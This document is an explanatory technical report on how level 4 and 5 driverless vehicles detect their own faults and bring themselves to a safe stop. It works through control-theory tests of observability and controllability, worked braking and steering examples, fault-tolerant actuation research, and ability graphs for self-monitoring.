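# Observability and Controllability in Driverless Vehicles: Self-Monitoring and Fallback at Levels 4 and 5

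## What observability, controllability and fallback mean when nobody is driving

Observability and controllability determine whether a driverless vehicle can deal with its own failures. Such a vehicle carries people or goods on public roads without a human driver, and some designs have no steering wheel. Tyres burst, computers lose power and fog closes in, much as with any other vehicle, but there is no driver to notice the trouble and pull over, so the vehicle has to do both. Observability is how far its driving system can infer, from its own measurements, the states of itself and its surroundings that matter for safety. Controllability is whether that system can use what still works to bring the vehicle to an acceptable state in time. The fallback is the response that depends on both, and without a driver it normally ends with the vehicle standing still.

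### Who drives and who performs the fallback

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a document that SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, first issued in January 2014. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), replaced one from June 2018, and the American National Standards Institute's web store still lists it as the most recent. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which the British standards catalogue marks as current but under review. A successor is in preparation, and the German standards body's entry for it, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, gives a starting date of August 2023.

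The "dynamic driving task", or driving task for short, is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to what happens on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination or route. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions the makers designed the system for, such as kinds of road, speeds, weather and times of day. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

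Automation has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a person performs at least part of the driving task and supervises whatever the system does. From level 3 upwards, the ADS performs the whole task while engaged, and these levels differ in who performs the fallback and whether an ODD limits the system.

| Level | Who performs the driving task | Who performs the fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
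| 3, conditional automation | ADS | A person who stands ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high automation | ADS | ADS | Limited |
| 5, full automation | ADS | ADS | Unlimited |

At level 3, the ADS issues a request to intervene when it detects a failure in itself or nears the edge of its ODD, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over. Some level 3 systems can also stop by themselves, for instance where there is a clear shoulder beside the lane. They are still level 3 because a level 4 system must manage the fallback whenever one is necessary, without relying on anyone, so its passenger may be asleep. Waymo's robotaxis are the familiar example of level 4, and Božović (2026) starts from them in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* to explain why level 5 is so hard to reach.

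A level 5 system has no ODD limits of its own and can drive wherever a typically skilled person could, but it still needs a fallback. SAE International lists white-out snow, flooded roads and glare ice as conditions that no driver can manage, in which a level 5 vehicle would pull over and wait. Because even level 5 has these limits, experts may disagree about where level 4 ends and level 5 begins, as Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a study of how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels.

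The level numbers are not a ranking, although Kim and colleagues note that people still use them as one. Shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades because barriers keep everything else out of their way, while a level 3 system in mixed traffic and bad weather has a much harder job. For fallbacks, it matters more that the manufacturer assigns a level to state its design intent. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level. "Level 4" means that the manufacturer intends the ADS to perform every fallback, and only tests and road experience provide evidence of how well it does so.

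### The senses of the two words

Observability and controllability are terms from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback. A system there has a state, which is a list of numbers such as a car's position, speed and rate of turn. It has inputs that change the state, such as steering angle and brake force, and outputs, which are what the sensors measure. In the simplest case

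dx/dt = Ax + Bu,  y = Cx

where x is the state, u the inputs, y the outputs, and the matrices A, B and C describe the machine. The system is controllable if some choice of u can take x from any value to any other in a finite time. It is observable if a finite record of u and y is enough to work out what x was at the start. Both are yes-or-no properties of a model, and engineers can check them by computing the rank of matrices built from A, B and C. Neither definition contains a road, another road user or a deadline.

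Safety engineers in the car industry use controllability in a different sense. In ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, it is a rating of how likely the people involved, especially the driver, are to avoid harm by reacting in time. A radio that suddenly plays at full volume is rated as easy to control because nearly every driver can cope with it, while steering that locks at motorway speed is rated as hard to control. Controllability is one of three ratings that together determine a hazard's risk class. It is awkward to apply to a driverless vehicle because it depends mainly on the driver's reactions.

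In ergonomics, a system is also called controllable when its user keeps command of the interface, including its pace. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, a study of remotely driven vehicles, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) present this definition alongside the control-engineering one, then adopt a practical definition of their own, under which a vehicle has lost controllability when it is no longer possible to interact with it to reach a desired location. Software engineers use "observability" to mean the logs and traces from which staff diagnose a running program. SAE International discourages using the word "control" on its own, partly because its technical, legal and popular meanings have little to do with one another.

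From here on, "controllability" alone means the system's own ability to bring the vehicle to an acceptable state in time, using whatever still works. This report uses "driver controllability" for the ISO 26262 rating and names control theory when referring to the mathematical property. "Observability" also has a broad meaning here, covering both the road and the vehicle.

A gap in observability can reduce a car's controllability in the sense that matters for a fallback, even if the car remains just as controllable in the mathematical sense. A Stanford Center for Internet and Society post on the meaning of minimal risk describes an automated vehicle that hits a deer and loses critical sensors. Its brakes and steering are intact, so a model of its motion is as controllable as before. But the ADS may be unable to detect whether the way from its lane to the shoulder is clear, and then stopping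 in the lane may be the best it can do.

A human driver provides a good deal of observability that no one has to design. In an example from SAE International, a faulty brake caliper makes a car pull to the left in stop-and-go traffic. At level 2 the driver sees the car drifting and corrects it. Even at level 3 a burst tyre needs no warning light, because the person in the seat feels the car pull and can steer it to the shoulder. Under the standard, that person is also expected to notice a broken suspension part that the ADS may not be monitoring. At level 4 the ADS has to do all of this itself. In the caliper example, it has to recognise the drift, correct for it, and continue in a restricted "limp-home" mode until it can stop.

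Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, describe the same transfer of work in engineering terms. From level 3 upwards, they write, the system needs monitoring mechanisms that detect, isolate and compensate for faults, and assess how well the automated driving is performing. A monitor is a component that checks another component, or the whole system, while the vehicle drives. Detecting and isolating faults are matters of observability, while compensating for them is a matter of controllability. Compensation depends on correct detection and isolation, because a system that attributes a fault to the wrong sensor may switch off the good one.

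### Three triggers

SAE International lists two triggers for a fallback: a system failure that affects the driving task and an exit from the ODD. BSI, the British standards body, has a similar list but separates mechanical breakdown from failure of the automation and adds a person's failure to respond to a request to take over. For a vehicle that must detect trouble on its own, it is useful to distinguish three triggers because they produce different signs.

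The simplest problem is a part that has failed, meaning it no longer does its job. For example, a camera delivers no image, or a brake actuator does not move on command. Such a failure often shows up in signals the vehicle already collects, as a missing message or a wrong voltage. But a failed sensor can also keep sending plausible data, which is among the worst cases.

A part may also work but perform too poorly for the situation. A camera facing a low sun passes every electrical check even though glare hides the pedestrian in front of it. Perception software can run without error and classify a person pushing a bicycle as something else. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise in this way, without any fault. This trigger also includes degradation, the reduced performance of a part that still does its job. For example, dirt on the window of a lidar, a sensor that measures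 distance with laser light, shortens its range long before it blocks the sensor completely. This trigger is hard to place in the J3016 scheme because SAE International defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably, and a camera that works as designed has not obviously malfunctioned.

Lastly, everything on board may be working while conditions are outside the ODD, such as snow for a system designed for dry roads, or a detour into streets beyond its permitted area. According to SAE International, however, brief changes such as obscured lane markings do not necessarily count as leaving the ODD, and the ADS determines when a change calls for a fallback. One of its examples is a level 3 motorway system that requires visible lane lines. The system handles a short stretch of faded paint by using its map and following the car ahead, but asks the person to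 take over when it meets a longer stretch.

A single event can set off several triggers. Heavy rain weakens a lidar's measurements and may also exceed the rainfall the system was designed for, and water that gets into a connector can then make the sensor fail completely. A vehicle that checks only for failed parts would respond only to the sensor failure, perhaps some minutes after it should have stopped.

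### From fault to standstill

A fallback is meant to end in a minimal-risk condition (MRC), a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The minimal-risk manoeuvre (MRM) is the driving that takes the vehicle from normal operation to the MRC. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a standard for such manoeuvres, treats the MRM as the response by which an ADS carries out an automated fallback. The vehicle may stop in its current lane, move to the shoulder or even drive back to the depot. Which of these counts as "minimal" risk is disputed, and Brettin and colleagues stress that a vehicle can reach an MRC and still pose an unacceptable risk.

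In this example, a driverless car is travelling along a city street at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when its forward sensing fails. At the same instant, a van pulls out of a side road and stops across the lane 40 metres ahead. The times are invented and show the order of events for a car that handles the failure well.

| Step | What happens | Time after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fault or limit | The forward sensors stop delivering usable data | 0 s |
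| Detection | A monitor establishes that the data are no longer valid | 0.2 s |
| Decision | The ADS selects a manoeuvre, here a stop in the lane | 0.3 s |
| Transfer | A backup computer takes over steering and braking | 0.5 s |
| Manoeuvre | The car brakes at 4 m/s² | 0.5 to 4.0 s |
| Standstill | The car stands 9 metres short of the van, hazard lights on | 4.0 s |
| Recovery | Staff clear the car to continue, or fetch it | Minutes or hours later |

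Some fallbacks skip the transfer step. If the main computer is healthy, the system that drove the car may also stop it. When the trigger is an approaching ODD limit, such as forecast fog, the decision can come long before the car reaches that limit. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which is draft guidance for the United Nations rules on automated driving, calls for the parking brake to be on at standstill, in addition to zero speed. The UN rules call the end state a "mitigated risk condition". The timeline includes recovery because a car stopped in a traffic lane is still an obstacle.

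The fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) is the time from a fault to the earliest moment at which the fault can cause a hazardous event if the vehicle does not respond. If the hazardous event is the collision with the van, the FTTI is 40 metres divided by 13.9 metres per second, or 2.9 seconds. A car without forward sensing cannot measure its distance to a van, so designers have to set the FTTI in advance, for the worst situation they consider credible.

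The time available before braking must begin is shorter. If v is the speed, a the deceleration, d the distance to the obstacle, and t the total time for detection, decision and transfer, the car stops short of the van only if

vt + v²/(2a) < d.

At 4 m/s² the braking itself takes up 24 metres. That leaves 16 metres, which the car covers in 1.1 seconds. If braking starts after 2 seconds, still well inside the FTTI, the car hits the van at about 35 km/h. (A successful stop, on the other hand, may finish after the FTTI has run out, as it does in the table, because a braking car takes longer to cover the distance.)

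If the car braked harder, at 8 m/s², it could wait longer before braking, up to 2.0 seconds, but this would shift some of the danger to whoever is behind. Several members of the same group had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle following. They varied the deceleration and the follower's reaction time. Brettin and colleagues report that, under the assumptions of that work, straight-line braking can count as unsafe.

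The car can still hit the van if it loses just one of these abilities. The monitor could correctly raise the alarm after 0.2 seconds, as before, but if the only computer able to command the brakes shares a power supply with the sensors and has failed with them, the car hits the van at close to 50 km/h. Alternatively, the brakes and backup computer could be in perfect order while the failed sensors keep sending well-formed data showing an empty street. If no monitor compares those data with anything else, nothing triggers the brakes, and the car hits the van at the same speed, after the same 2.9 seconds. Improving the ability that still worked, with a better monitor in the first case or a second brake circuit in the second, would not have prevented either crash.

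The short time available also affects how engineers design the response. Nolte and colleagues argue that an automated vehicle should have two ways to react. The first is to adapt its ordinary tactical decisions to what it can still do, for example by driving more slowly when its sensor range shrinks. But tactical decisions can take seconds, and critical errors need a much faster response, so the vehicle may also need a redundant fallback layer. The car in the example has only 1.1 seconds, so it needs the faster response. If its sensing had instead faded over ten minutes of thickening fog, slowing down early could have made an abrupt stop unnecessary.

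All of this assumes that enough of the ADS survives to carry out the manoeuvre, which SAE International makes a condition of any fallback at levels 4 and 5. If the backup power fails after the main supply, or all the computers fail, only a "failure mitigation strategy" remains. This is a function of the vehicle rather than of the ADS, and it brings the vehicle to a controlled stop wherever it is. Such a stop does not count as reaching an MRC. In the example, a brake controller might apply the brakes once commands stop arriving, with no information about the van ahead or the traffic behind.

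## The control-theory tests and what they say about a damaged vehicle

Control theory has exact tests for observability and controllability, and engineers can run them on a model of a car with any part removed. The tests reliably show when a fault has made some part of the car's motion impossible to observe or control. But a fallback also needs enough control to stop the car in time, and checking for that takes stricter tests that require much more computation and stronger assumptions.

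### The two rank tests

Both tests use the linear model introduced earlier, dx/dt = Ax + Bu with measurements y = Cx. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the inputs act on it, and C what the sensors measure. A car's dynamics are not linear, so engineers approximate the true equations around one driving condition, such as following a straight lane at constant speed. The approximation holds only for small deviations from that condition.

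Rudolf Kalman introduced observability and controllability around 1960. The observability test works because a series of measurements also reveals rates of change. With no input, the measurement is Cx, its rate of change is CAx, the rate of change of that is CA²x, and so on. Each row of these matrices gives one equation for the unknown state x. A state made up of n numbers needs n independent equations, so engineers stack the rows of C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ and count how many are independent. That count is the rank, and the system is observable if it equals n. Adding rows from higher powers of A never raises the rank, because they are combinations of earlier rows. Li (2026) derives the test in full in *State Estimation* and shows that known inputs do not affect the result.

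A system is controllable if some input can take its state anywhere. An input first pushes the state in the directions given by the columns of B, and the system's own motion then carries that push into the directions given by the columns of AB, A²B and so on. As Li shows in *State-Space Modelling and Analysis* (2026), the system is controllable if the columns of B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B include n independent ones.

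A vehicle can pass an observability test even if its sensor is imprecise. In Li's example, speed is observable in a vehicle with an inaccurate speedometer but not in one with no motion sensor.

### A car in its lane

The smallest useful model of lane keeping has three states: the car's distance p from the lane centre, its heading θ relative to the road, and the angle δ of its front wheels. The car drives at constant speed v and has a wheelbase L, and its steering follows a commanded angle u with a lag τ:

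dp/dt = vθ,  dθ/dt = (v/L)δ,  dδ/dt = (u − δ)/τ

The rows of A are therefore (0, v, 0), (0, 0, v/L) and (0, 0, −1/τ).

Li first supposes that the car measures only its lateral position p, for instance from the lane markings. Then C is (1, 0, 0), CA is (0, v, 0) and CA² is (0, 0, v²/L). Stacked, these rows form the matrix diag(1, v, v²/L), which has full rank whenever v is not zero. One sensor is enough because the speed of the sideways drift gives the heading, and the rate at which that speed changes gives the wheel angle. A car whose steering-angle sensor fails could in principle calculate the angle from its lane camera.

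At standstill, two of the three rows become zero because a parked car's position does not show which way it points. The car therefore fails the test when stopped, which is the state a fallback aims for, but the failure is harmless there.

If the car measures only its heading, C is (0, 1, 0), CA is (0, 0, v/L) and CA² is (0, 0, −v/(Lτ)). The rank is two, and the first entry of every row is zero, so the lateral position p is unobservable. A car driving parallel to the road in the wrong lane would measure the same heading as one in the right lane.

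This result can be too pessimistic for a short fallback, because the rank test uses only the measurements and leaves out anything known beforehand. The car knew its position just before the fault and can track its movement from there. The driverless car in the earlier example covers 31 metres between the fault and standstill. If its heading is wrong by half a degree, it ends up about 27 centimetres to one side, which is usually tolerable for a stop in the lane. After a kilometre, the same heading error would put it almost nine metres off.

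### Losing the steering

With working steering, the three columns for the controllability test are (0, 0, 1/τ), (0, v/(Lτ), −1/τ²) and (v²/(Lτ), −v/(Lτ²), 1/τ³). They are independent as long as the car is moving, so the model is controllable through steering, as Li also finds. If the steering actuator fails, B and the rank both become zero. A car travelling at 50 km/h with its wheels straight and its heading one degree off the direction of the road then drifts sideways 24 centimetres every second, and no command can correct it.

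The brakes may be able to. Braking the wheels on one side harder than those on the other, known as differential braking, produces a turning moment M. To include it, the model needs the rate of turn r as its third state in place of the wheel angle. With the front wheels held straight and sideways slip left out,

dp/dt = vθ,  dθ/dt = r,  dr/dt = −cr + M/J

where J is the car's resistance to being turned and c the damping from the tyres. The columns are now (0, 0, 1/J), (0, 1/J, −c/J) and (v/J, −c/J, c²/J), and the rank is three again while the car moves. By this test, differential braking restores everything that the steering failure took away.

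Tests on a real vehicle partly support this. *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (2022) compares evasive manoeuvres by steering alone, by differential braking alone and by both together. Either method could perform the manoeuvre alone, but combining them moved the vehicle further sideways. Uneven braking at the front axle also had a side effect that the simple model leaves out, turning the steering towards the less-braked wheel, against the manoeuvre.

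Other designs use that same coupling to steer. If the steering motor has stopped and the front wheels can turn freely, braking one of them can turn both in the desired direction. In the survey *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control*, Stolte (2021) notes that this "steer-by-brake" works only with suitable suspension geometry, so the suspension's design partly determines whether the brakes can replace the steering.

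Differential braking may also respond more slowly than the steering it replaces. On the test vehicle in *Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing* (2026), the steering responds after 30 milliseconds and the brakes after about 150. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.7 metres in the extra time. Steering is not always faster, since braking helped make up for steering lag in the evasion tests. Differential braking also reduces the speed it needs to work.

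### Measuring how much is left

A rank is a whole number and falls only when an ability is lost completely. If a fault leaves the steering with one per cent of its normal effect, the rank is still three. Li applies the test to two rods hinged end to end and balanced on a moving cart, and finds the system controllable, even though balancing the rods is so difficult that it might seem impossible.

Passing the tests also doesn't mean that a particular controller will work. In the lane-keeping model, the obvious backup is to steer back towards the lane centre in proportion to the car's distance from it. Li proves that this is unstable however strong the correction is. The car is controllable, and it is observable from its position alone, but a controller that ignores the heading keeps overshooting.

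Gramians measure the degree of both properties. They are matrices that add up the effect of the measurements or inputs over a period of T seconds:

W_o = ∫ exp(A′t) C′C exp(At) dt,  W_c = ∫ exp(At) BB′ exp(A′t) dt

Both integrals run from 0 to T, and a prime marks a transposed matrix. The number x₀′W_o x₀ is the total squared signal that a starting state x₀ produces in the sensors. If it is small, noise easily hides the state. The number x₁′W_c⁻¹x₁ is the least total squared input that takes the system from zero to a target state x₁ in T seconds. Each Gramian is invertible exactly when the system passes the corresponding rank test.

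Engineers often extend the integrals to infinity for systems that settle by themselves, and Li uses an integral of the same form to prove that such systems are stable. A car does not return to its lane by itself, so T has to be finite here. A finite T suits a fallback because a fallback has a deadline.

If a car infers its heading from a noisy lateral position, and the steering state is left out for simplicity, the Gramian gives a typical heading error proportional to 1/(vT^1.5), where v is speed and T is the duration of the data. The error is ten times as large at 5 km/h as at 50 km/h. At a given speed, it is eight times as large with a quarter of a second of data as with a full second. The observability rank is two in all of these cases.

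For control, the example is a car that moves 3.5 metres sideways, from its lane to the shoulder, and ends up parallel to the road. If the wheels respond instantly, the least steering effort is proportional to 1/T³, where T is the time the manoeuvre takes, so halving the time takes eight times the effort. A weakened actuator increases the effort further. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) simulates a power-steering failure that halves the steering output. Measured by the Gramian, such a fault quadruples the effort for every manoeuvre.

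### Grip, deadlines and recoverable sets

Gramians place no upper limit on the input. The table shows the least-effort way to make the 3.5-metre shift at 50 km/h in a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase.

| Time allowed | Relative effort | Largest wheel angle | Largest sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 1 | 1° | 1.3 m/s² |
| 2 s | 8 | 4° | 5.3 m/s² |
| 1 s | 64 | 17° | 21 m/s² |

All three versions require finite effort, so the Gramian rules none of them out. The steering can also reach 17 degrees. But tyres on a dry road can produce only about 8 m/s² of acceleration, so the one-second version is impossible, and the two-second version may also be impossible on a wet road.

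Braking makes this worse. A tyre can produce only a limited total force, a limit engineers draw as a "friction circle", and *Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026) describes how braking leaves less of that force for cornering. If a wet road allows a total acceleration of 5 m/s², a car braking at 4 m/s² has 3 m/s² left for cornering (since 3² + 4² = 5²), and a car braking at the full 5 m/s² has none.

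A stricter test has to include these limits, the deadline and everything the car could hit. The reachable set of a system contains every state it can get to in a given time with the inputs available to it. A recoverable set contains every starting state from which some available input brings the vehicle to an acceptable state by the deadline without passing through an unsafe one. This is close to a formal definition of the controllability that a fallback requires.

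The stopping condition from the earlier example, vt + v²/(2a) < d, describes a simple recoverable set, which contains the combinations of speed v and distance d from which the car can still stop, given reaction time t and braking deceleration a. Suppose a fault in one brake circuit halves the deceleration in that example to 2 m/s². The rank is unchanged because the brakes still work, but braking now takes 48 metres, so the car hits the van 40 metres ahead even if it reacts instantly.

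The fault in this example shrinks the recoverable set, so a car that was driving normally is now outside it, even though the fault has not changed its speed or position. To keep a fallback available, an ADS has to drive within the smaller set before anything fails, which requires predicting how well the car could still steer and brake after the damage.

For realistic cars, there is no known formula for the boundary between the states a car can recover from and those it can't. Ilie and colleagues explored this boundary by trial, starting simulated skidding cars from 294 loss-of-control states. They counted a car as recovered when seven quantities, including its sideslip, rate of turn and distance from the intended path, were within set bounds. A controller that had first learned to race, and so to drift, improved recovery by 187 per cent over a standard path-following controller. On a one-tenth-scale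 car, it recovered half the time from a state that the standard controller never recovered from.

Such trials identify the states from which one particular controller can recover. A failed trial does not prove that recovery is impossible, because a better controller might succeed. The trials also assumed that the car's state was known and did not cover perception.

### What research on failed actuators covers

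Stolte, motivated by vehicles at levels 4 and 5, reviewed 172 publications on using healthy actuators to make up for a failed one. Duplicating every actuator adds expense and weight and takes up space, and using the brakes to steer might avoid some of this. It could also serve as a backup if more than one part fails.

The table gives the number of publications on each kind of fault, and many publications cover several kinds. The last column expresses each fault in terms of the linear model.

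| Fault | Publications | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel receives no drive or brake torque | 66 | An input disappears |
| Reduced range of torque | 54 | Tighter input limits |
| Constant unwanted torque | 15 | An input disappears, a steady disturbance appears |
| Locked or spinning wheel | 6 | Tyre forces leave the linear range |
| Steering stuck at an angle | 35 | An input disappears, a steady disturbance appears |
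| Steering turns freely | 23 | An input disappears, tyre forces move the wheels |
| Reduced range of steering angle | 20 | Tighter input limits |
| Reduced steering speed | 5 | Tighter limit on the rate of steering |
| Burst tyre | 23 | The car's own dynamics change |

The rank test can detect a lost input but not tighter limits, so it is useless for the second-largest group in the table.

Stolte concludes that cars can cope with such faults under many different arrangements of actuators, even in dynamic driving. But the evidence is mostly from simulation, and tests with real hardware or vehicles are rare. The simulated cars are also unusual, because 107 publications assume a separate drive motor for every wheel, while only 50 use individually controlled brakes on all wheels, which ordinary production cars already have. Many of the controllers take their targets from a human driver's steering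 wheel and pedals. Only 43 follow a path, which is closer to what a driverless car needs.

Most of the studies show that a method works in a chosen manoeuvre but do not look for the point at which it fails. Speeds, manoeuvres and vehicles differ so much between studies that Stolte considers a general comparison hardly possible. The missing limits matter most for a safety case, because a manufacturer would have to show that a car with failed steering can still follow every curve in its ODD, at the speeds it drives there, on a wet road, and a successful lane change in simulation is weak evidence for that.

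Later research on serious hardware failures also concentrates on keeping enough controllability for an emergency manoeuvre, according to the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The review describes one method that detects a weakened actuator and compensates for it at the same time. Another method, for burst tyres, shares the steering with a human driver according to how panicked the driver is, so it would not help in a car without a driver.

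### Losing sight of other road users

All these faults concern the car's own motion. A car with perfect brakes and steering can still lose track of the vehicles around it, and the best response then depends on where they might have gone. *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* (Laine, Chiu and Tomlin, 2020) works out when a vehicle can still guarantee that it avoids another one it can no longer see.

Ordinary collision avoidance relies on the car continuing to detect the obstacle. The car may plan a path through space the obstacle could enter, because it should detect that movement in time to respond. Laine and colleagues instead assume that observations may stop at any moment and never return, so the car needs a manoeuvre that is safe wherever the obstacle goes.

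They treat the problem as a differential game, in which the players continuously control quantities such as speed and rate of turn. The car commits to a course first, knowing only the obstacle's last observed position. The obstacle then picks the most dangerous response. This order of moves makes it a Stackelberg game. The score is the smallest safety margin between the two at any time, which the car tries to maximize and the obstacle tries to minimize. If the car can keep the margin from falling below zero, the starting position is safe.

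Solving this directly would mean searching through every course and every response to it. Because the car and the obstacle move independently, the calculation splits into two simpler stages:

1. Compute the obstacle's reachable set for each moment after the last observation. With both vehicles' sizes added, this gives a growing region that the car must stay out of.
2. Work backwards to find every starting state from which the car can stay out of that region throughout.

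Each stage requires solving a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a type of partial differential equation common in optimal control. The safe starting positions make up the "eyes-closed safety kernel". A computer solves these equations in advance and stores the results in a table. On the road, the car can drive freely inside the kernel. If its view fails or it gets close to the kernel's edge, it looks up the evasive action within milliseconds.

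In the worked example, the car has a top speed of 4 units and a maximum turning rate of 1 radian per second, while the obstacle's limits are 3 units and 0.75 radians per second. Over five seconds, a starting state is unsafe only if the two already overlap, or if the car is heading for the obstacle and is too close to turn away. In one safe case, the car starts inside the area the obstacle can reach, facing the obstacle, and still escapes.

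Much of this is possible because the car is faster than the obstacle. It also has open ground in every direction, whereas a car on a street has to deal with kerbs and other traffic, some of it faster. Stopping is not automatically safe in this game either, since the obstacle may drive into a stationary car. Real drivers rarely try to do that, so the guarantee is stronger than a street requires and makes the car more cautious. The kernel is strictly smaller than the set of positions that are safe for a car that can keep watching the obstacle.

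The method can also allow for obstacles the car has not yet seen, by assuming that one may be anywhere beyond its sensing range. In the example that range is a circle around the car, so the method would not account for a van inside the circle but hidden in a side road.

Computation limits the method further. The computer divides each state variable into steps and calculates a value for every combination. With 50 steps each, three variables give 125,000 combinations and six give more than 15 billion. The example has six variables, which Laine and colleagues reduced to three by describing the car's position relative to the obstacle's last known position. A junction with several cars, cyclists and pedestrians cannot be reduced so easily. Other designs offer no guarantee and prepare one manoeuvre at a time. In *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver*, Duerr, Ziehn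 and colleagues (2024) describe an emergency stop that the car sets up before a failure and then executes "blindly".

### Where the mathematics stops applying

The main gap in these tests is learned perception, the neural networks that turn camera, lidar and radar data into a list of road users. An observability test needs a measurement model, which predicts a sensor's output from a known state. Li gives a one-line model for a sensor that measures the distance to a landmark. No one has an equivalent formula for a network that processes street scenes. The network's output depends on lighting, clothing and background, which are not part of the state.

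The rank test also requires a fixed number of state variables, but perception has to determine how many road users there are. If the network misses a pedestrian, the model contains no variable for that pedestrian, and engineers can still find the remaining state fully observable.

Perception errors also differ from ordinary sensor noise. The Kalman filter, the standard way of estimating a state from imperfect measurements, treats errors as random scatter around the true value, so more measurements improve the estimate. But a network may mistake a parked lorry for open sky in every frame, and the filter then calculates a smaller and smaller uncertainty for an estimate that is still wrong.

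Laine and colleagues developed their method because of this fragility, but the method deals only with what happens after the car has detected the problem. Its guarantee requires the car to detect the loss of observations instantly, and they leave that detection to other methods for identifying perception faults. Engineers could allow for a known delay by assuming older observations and a later start to the evasive action. They can't do this for an error that no onboard system ever detects, because the delay has no upper limit.

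## How a vehicle keeps track of what it can still do

After a driverless vehicle detects a fault, it has to work out how the fault affects its driving. Computing a recoverable set would answer this precisely but takes too long on the road. Schubert, Loba and colleagues note in *Conformal Prediction of Motion Control Performance for an Automated Vehicle* (2024) that many researchers consider such calculations intractable above five state variables, while a car with four individually steered wheels can need ten. Engineers therefore give the vehicle a simpler model of its own abilities, which translates a weak part into a limit on behaviour, such as a lower top speed or a ban on lane changes.

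### Why fault codes are not enough

Conventional diagnosis checks individual points in a vehicle and records a yes-or-no result for each, usually as a fault code. A code can identify a dead wheel motor, but not the speed the car can sustain with the other three.

The same loss can also have different consequences. Nolte and colleagues describe two automated cars at a junction, each with one blind side, which a list of fault codes would show as one lost field of view in each car. The first can't see behind it. It can still cross the junction, but it should not brake hard, because another vehicle may be following closely. The second can't see to its left, where one of the other roads joins, so all it can safely do is stop.

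Nolte and colleagues call the manoeuvres open to a vehicle its admissible action space:

A_adm = A_env ∩ A_int

A_env contains the manoeuvres that the surroundings allow, and A_int contains those that the vehicle's own condition allows. For the first car, a cyclist on the right removes the right turn from A_env, and its lack of rear sensing removes hard braking from A_int.

Nolte and colleagues consider it unlikely that manufacturers will duplicate every sensor, computer and actuator, because of the cost and the physical limits of sensors. Full duplication would let the vehicle switch to a spare part and drive on as before, but it would still have to predict whether it was about to leave its ODD.

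### From ability graphs to self-awareness

Much of the research on these models comes from TU Braunschweig in Germany. Markus Maurer, who now heads its vehicle electronics group, argued in 2000 that a vehicle needs "a model of itself in order to react responsibly". In *Ability and skill graphs for system modeling, online monitoring, and decision support* (2015), Reschka, Bagschik and colleagues proposed drawing this model as a graph. Each node is one part of the driving task, such as tracking other vehicles, with arrows to everything it depends on. Sensors and actuators are at the bottom.

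The graph has two versions. Designers use the skill graph to list what each part of the task requires. The ability graph runs in the vehicle, and each of its nodes also has a current performance level. Reschka and colleagues used these names the other way round, but Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) swapped them in *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* to correct a translation error from German. *How to Drive* (2024) notes that authors still use the terms inconsistently.

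An ability graph is one part of a vehicle's self-representation, which Nolte and colleagues defined in 2020 as the set of explicit internal models of the vehicle's own properties. Other models in the set describe its shape, its dynamics and the structure of its hardware and software. Self-perception is the process of acquiring knowledge about the vehicle's internal state, using both internal sensors and those that observe the road. Their definition of self-awareness, which follows one from NASA and does not involve consciousness, requires a vehicle to know its internal state and surroundings, assess its current capabilities and project them into the future.

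### A small graph for lane following

*A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs* (Jatzkowski, Menzel and colleagues, 2021) gives a basic skill graph for keeping a car in its lane. The car has to plan a path within the lane, which requires perceiving the lane's course and estimating the car's own position and motion. It also has to control its sideways motion, normally through the steering.

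The table shows a simplified version with invented numbers. Dirt on the camera window cuts the visible stretch of lane from 60 metres to 20.

| Ability | Depends on | Clean camera | Dirty camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the lane | Planning a path, controlling sideways motion | 50 km/h, the street's limit | 39 km/h |
| Plan a path | Seeing the lane ahead, estimating own motion | Up to 72 km/h | Up to 39 km/h |
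| See the lane ahead | Camera | 60 m | 20 m |
| Estimate own motion | Motion sensors or camera | Normal | Normal |
| Control sideways motion | Steering, estimating own motion | Normal | Normal |

The speeds are set so that the car can stop within the distance it can see. With the 0.5-second reaction time and 4 m/s² braking from the earlier van example, the maximum speed is 72 km/h when the car can see 60 metres ahead and 39 km/h when it can see 20. The weakest input limits an ability that needs all of its inputs. If any one of several inputs is enough, as in estimating the car's motion, the ability depends on the best one, so the dirty camera has no effect on that estimate.

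Jatzkowski and colleagues also allow the car to take the lane's course from a digital map. The map would still provide this when the camera is dirty, but it would not show a stopped van, so having the map doesn't raise the speed limit in this example.

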